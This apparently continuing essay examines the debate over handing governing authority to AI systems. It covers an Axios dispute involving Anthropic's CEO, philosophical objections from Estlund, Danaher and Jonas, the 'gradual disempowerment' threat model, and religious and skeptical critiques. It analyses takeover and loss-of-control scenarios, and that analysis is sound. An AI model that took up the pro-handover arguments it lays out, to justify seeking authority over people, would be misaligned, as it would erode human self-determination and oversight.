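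Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi considered the Axios framing uncharitable and found Amodei's post consistent with his other public statements.

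The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both could be true, because the report's main claim was about what some employees think and Amodei's denial was about his own opinion. Axios did not say how many employees hold the view, and nobody outside the company can check.

Amodei's distinction accounts for most of the remarks fairly well. Leading a research group is a task, at least if people choose what the research is for. He pointed out that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let the Pentagon use its current models in autonomous weapons. The distinction works less well for AI finance ministers and for an economy in which machines decide what to reward, because both involve choices about how a society should run. In the essay he offered such an economy as one possibility among several, all with "tons of possible problems", and stressed that countries should adopt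 AI advice only in ways that respect their self-determination. The remarks therefore don't show that he favours rule by AI, but they help explain why readers thought he might.

His charge against his rivals is partly fair. Every leading company, including those whose leaders talk most about human agency, sells increasingly autonomous products. But Wang also said that Meta had delayed a model for months over safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on customers rather than on AI that improves itself. If true, these claims go beyond slogans. All sides also had commercial motives. The rivals compete with Anthropic, whose shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the dispute, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

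### The argument for handing over authority

Axios summarised the reasoning of people who favour handover as the view that once AI demonstrably protects people better than any person can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Applied to government, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent machine would govern better than people do, with fewer wars, less disease and fairer laws.
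2. Everyone has a claim to the best government available, because bad government kills and impoverishes people.
3. So people who refuse to let the machine govern wrong everyone who would have been better off.

The first step assumes that people agree on what better government is, but voters who accept the same forecast of a wealth tax's effects can still disagree about the tax. Evidence is also scarce, because nobody can test machine rule in a hundred countries for fifty years the way Waymo can compare crashes over millions of miles.

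In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not in itself give someone authority. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and answers the expert with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dinner guest who knows all about nutrition has no right to order her host to put down the cake. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he thinks authority needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. They would presumably disagree about a machine's wisdom too, especially if their only evidence of it came from the company that built the machine.

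Estlund himself supplies the best counterexample. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the wounded, and he refuses to take orders from her. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong for him to refuse it. A supporter of handing power to a machine can reply that a machine able to end poverty is in the flight attendant's position. But everyone at the crash can see what needs doing, and her authority ends when the ambulances arrive, so the comparison supports at most temporary emergency powers.

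### Self-determination and its price

Another objection is that people value governing themselves even when somebody else would do it better. Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of an essay for The New York Times, asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China far more powerful than every other country. Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, but would permanently lose control of their future. Klein argues that the technologists' utopia is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

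Many Americans would refuse to press the button, which suggests that they care about more than wealth. Some might refuse only because they distrust the Chinese government, though, and a machine need not have a rival nation's ambitions. Sutton raises the harder problem that most people have little influence over their governments now. One vote among 100 million almost never decides an election. But voters together can remove a government, and rulers who know this have a reason to listen.

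People accept some harm in order to run their own affairs. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that Altman told Politico the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's agency, though not a catastrophic loss of control. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and their families might not think that giving up self-government for a cure was a terrible deal. But they shouldn't have to make that deal, because a machine can design a cancer drug without governing anyone.

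### Rule that nobody can follow

In a 2016 article, "The Threat of Algocracy", John Danaher used "algocracy" to mean government that relies on algorithms to structure and constrain what people do. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. As algorithms get better at finding patterns that nobody can follow, people become less able to do either, even if the results are excellent. Danaher considered resisting such systems and accommodating them, for example by making them easier to understand or enhancing people's own abilities. He doubted that either response would fully succeed.

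Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, and most people don't consider the bank illegitimate for that reason. But economists outside the bank understand it, and they can tell the public when the bank makes a mistake. If a machine's reasoning were beyond every expert, nobody could warn the public in this way. The machine could offer simple explanations, but people would have no way to check whether those were its actual reasons. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an interviewer his biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

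People might also be unable to take authority back. Altman has warned that they could cede control to far more capable systems "intentionally or accidentally", and "we can't get it back", according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. This makes it valuable to test a machine for longer before handing over. Suppose a good machine government would bring 1,000 years of benefits and a bad one would bring none. There is a 5% chance the machine is bad, and ten more years of testing would cut this to 1%. Handing over now is then worth 950 years of benefits on average (0.95 × 1,000), while waiting is worth about 980 (0.99 × 990). The advantage of waiting would be larger if a bad machine were worse than human rule.

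Invented numbers can also make handing over now look better than waiting. If the benefits would last only 100 years, handing over now would be worth 95 years and waiting about 89. Someone who expects human governments to start a nuclear war soon would think waiting is riskier still. But even someone confident in that forecast can recognise that a mistaken handover might never be corrected, while a mistaken refusal can be corrected later as long as people survive.

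### Where the comparison with autocracy fails

Amodei wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". This is nearly right as an argument about legitimacy, because being efficient does not give a general or a machine the right to rule people who have not consented.

Several practical objections to autocrats don't apply to a machine. Autocrats enrich their families, punish critics out of wounded pride and hear only what frightened officials tell them. A machine might have no such motives, and engineers could test it on thousands of imagined crises before it took office, which nobody can do with a general.

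A machine could be worse than a human autocrat in other respects. Autocrats grow old and die, and they depend on soldiers and tax collectors who can refuse orders. In 1989 Romania's army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. A government that used machines as its police would not have this weakness. The machine's owners might also be the real autocrats, if they could secretly change its instructions.

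The comparison also fails if voters choose the machine and can dismiss it. Many legislatures give a central bank an inflation target and let it set interest rates independently. Most people do not regard the bank as a dictatorship, because the legislature can change its mandate or abolish it. An AI central banker on the same terms would be more like an unusual civil servant than an autocrat. The arrangement would remain legitimate only while people still knew how to run monetary policy themselves, because otherwise they could not realistically dismiss the machine.

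### Losing authority without giving it away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that authority could also pass to machines without anyone deciding that it should, even if the machines never rebel or have goals of their own. Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them, the paper observes. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and people lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. Each loss makes the next more likely. For example, firms that no longer employ anyone could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

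Ball describes the same mechanism in a single company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If human managers only slow the company down, competition pushes them to take their "hands off the wheel". Every manager might prefer a world where people stayed in charge, but a manager who kept control while competitors gave it up would lose to them.

Part of Kulveit's argument is realistic. Some governments that live on oil money can pay their soldiers without taxing anybody, and they often give their citizens little attention. But oil-rich Norway remains a democracy, largely because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Pensioners are another counterexample, since most don't work or fight, yet they have great political influence because they vote. A supporter of Kulveit's argument could answer that pensioners live among relatives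 whose work the state still needs. That might be true, but then the argument depends on almost everyone losing their economic role, which hasn't happened anywhere.

Another objection is that obedient machines would leave power with their owners. The result would be rule by a few rich people, a familiar danger with familiar remedies such as taxes, competition law and public ownership. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even the owners would have to follow their machines' advice or lose to rivals who did. Their argument is a plausible account of how several pressures might combine, though it does not predict when. Organisations have adopted AI slowly, which gives legislatures time to respond. Laws would be needed, because good intentions inside individual firms would not be enough.

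### Duties to later generations and religious arguments

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that technology required a new kind of ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people can now harm future generations, who have no vote and can't complain. His rule was that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. When that is at stake, he thought, they should give more weight to a bad forecast than to a good one, because nobody has the right to gamble with everything that belongs to others.

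Jonas held that for human life to be "genuine", there must continue to be people capable of responsibility, beyond mere survival. Comfortable descendants whom a machine looked after like pets would not meet that requirement. Elon Musk expects something like this and has said that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

Jonas is an awkward source for defenders of democracy, however, because he doubted that elected governments could impose the sacrifices the environment required, and he saw advantages in a well-informed autocracy. The same reasoning could be used to defend a wise machine that protected the climate for people not yet born. His rule about bad forecasts can also support either refusing or adopting AI, since refusing it might leave later generations with diseases it would have cured. Jonas's best reply is that a later generation may be unable to recover authority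 its parents gave away, while it can still adopt a technology they refused.

The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Antiqua et nova*, which two Vatican departments published in January 2025, treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not another form of it. The document describes human intelligence as belonging to a person with a body, relationships and an openness to truth and to God. It argues that only such a person is a moral agent who can accept the consequences of a choice, so responsibility has to remain with people. It also warns that treating AI as a substitute for God is idolatry.

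Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. By June 2026 he was warning of "new forms of slavery", according to Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said on *The Axios Show* that in Genesis God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

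A law for everyone needs grounds that people can accept without sharing these beliefs. But secular arguments for human rule can be thin. Ball defends what he calls "human chauvinism" by arguing that people built civilisation and have earned a continuing right to direct it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* objects that he has no account of what makes human life valuable, so he can't explain why human primacy is worth defending. That is a fair criticism of an argument that rests only on history. The argument from self-determination needs a less ambitious premise, that people should have a say in the rules they live under. If machines also turned out to have interests, it would require people to share power with them, but not to hand it over.

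### Critics who think the question is itself hype

Some critics refuse to discuss the terms of a handover because they think doing so takes the industry's promises too seriously. Kapoor and Narayanan called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in their 2025 essay. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They also argue that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse, for example by concentrating AI in a few approved companies. The same worry applies to the measures Ball would consider, which according to The Harvard Salient include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry.

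The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow worries more about what employers do with AI now. He calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur" and a person directed by one a "reverse centaur", and he gives Uber and Amazon as examples of companies that use algorithms to direct workers. The historian Jill Lepore objects to the people behind the machines. In an interview with Hedges, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, she traces their wish for automated government to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run the economy instead of politicians. She thinks the public still has time to take charge of the technology.

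These critics are right that talk of a godlike machine can flatter the companies that hope to build it and distract from problems such as an app suspending a driver without explanation. But the prospect of such a machine is harder to dismiss than it was in 2025, given the mathematics that AI has since done. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that they don't know what comes after the world they describe. People can also ask who should govern without believing in superintelligence. A council could let a mediocre program set its housing policy next year, and its tenants would have most of the same objections.
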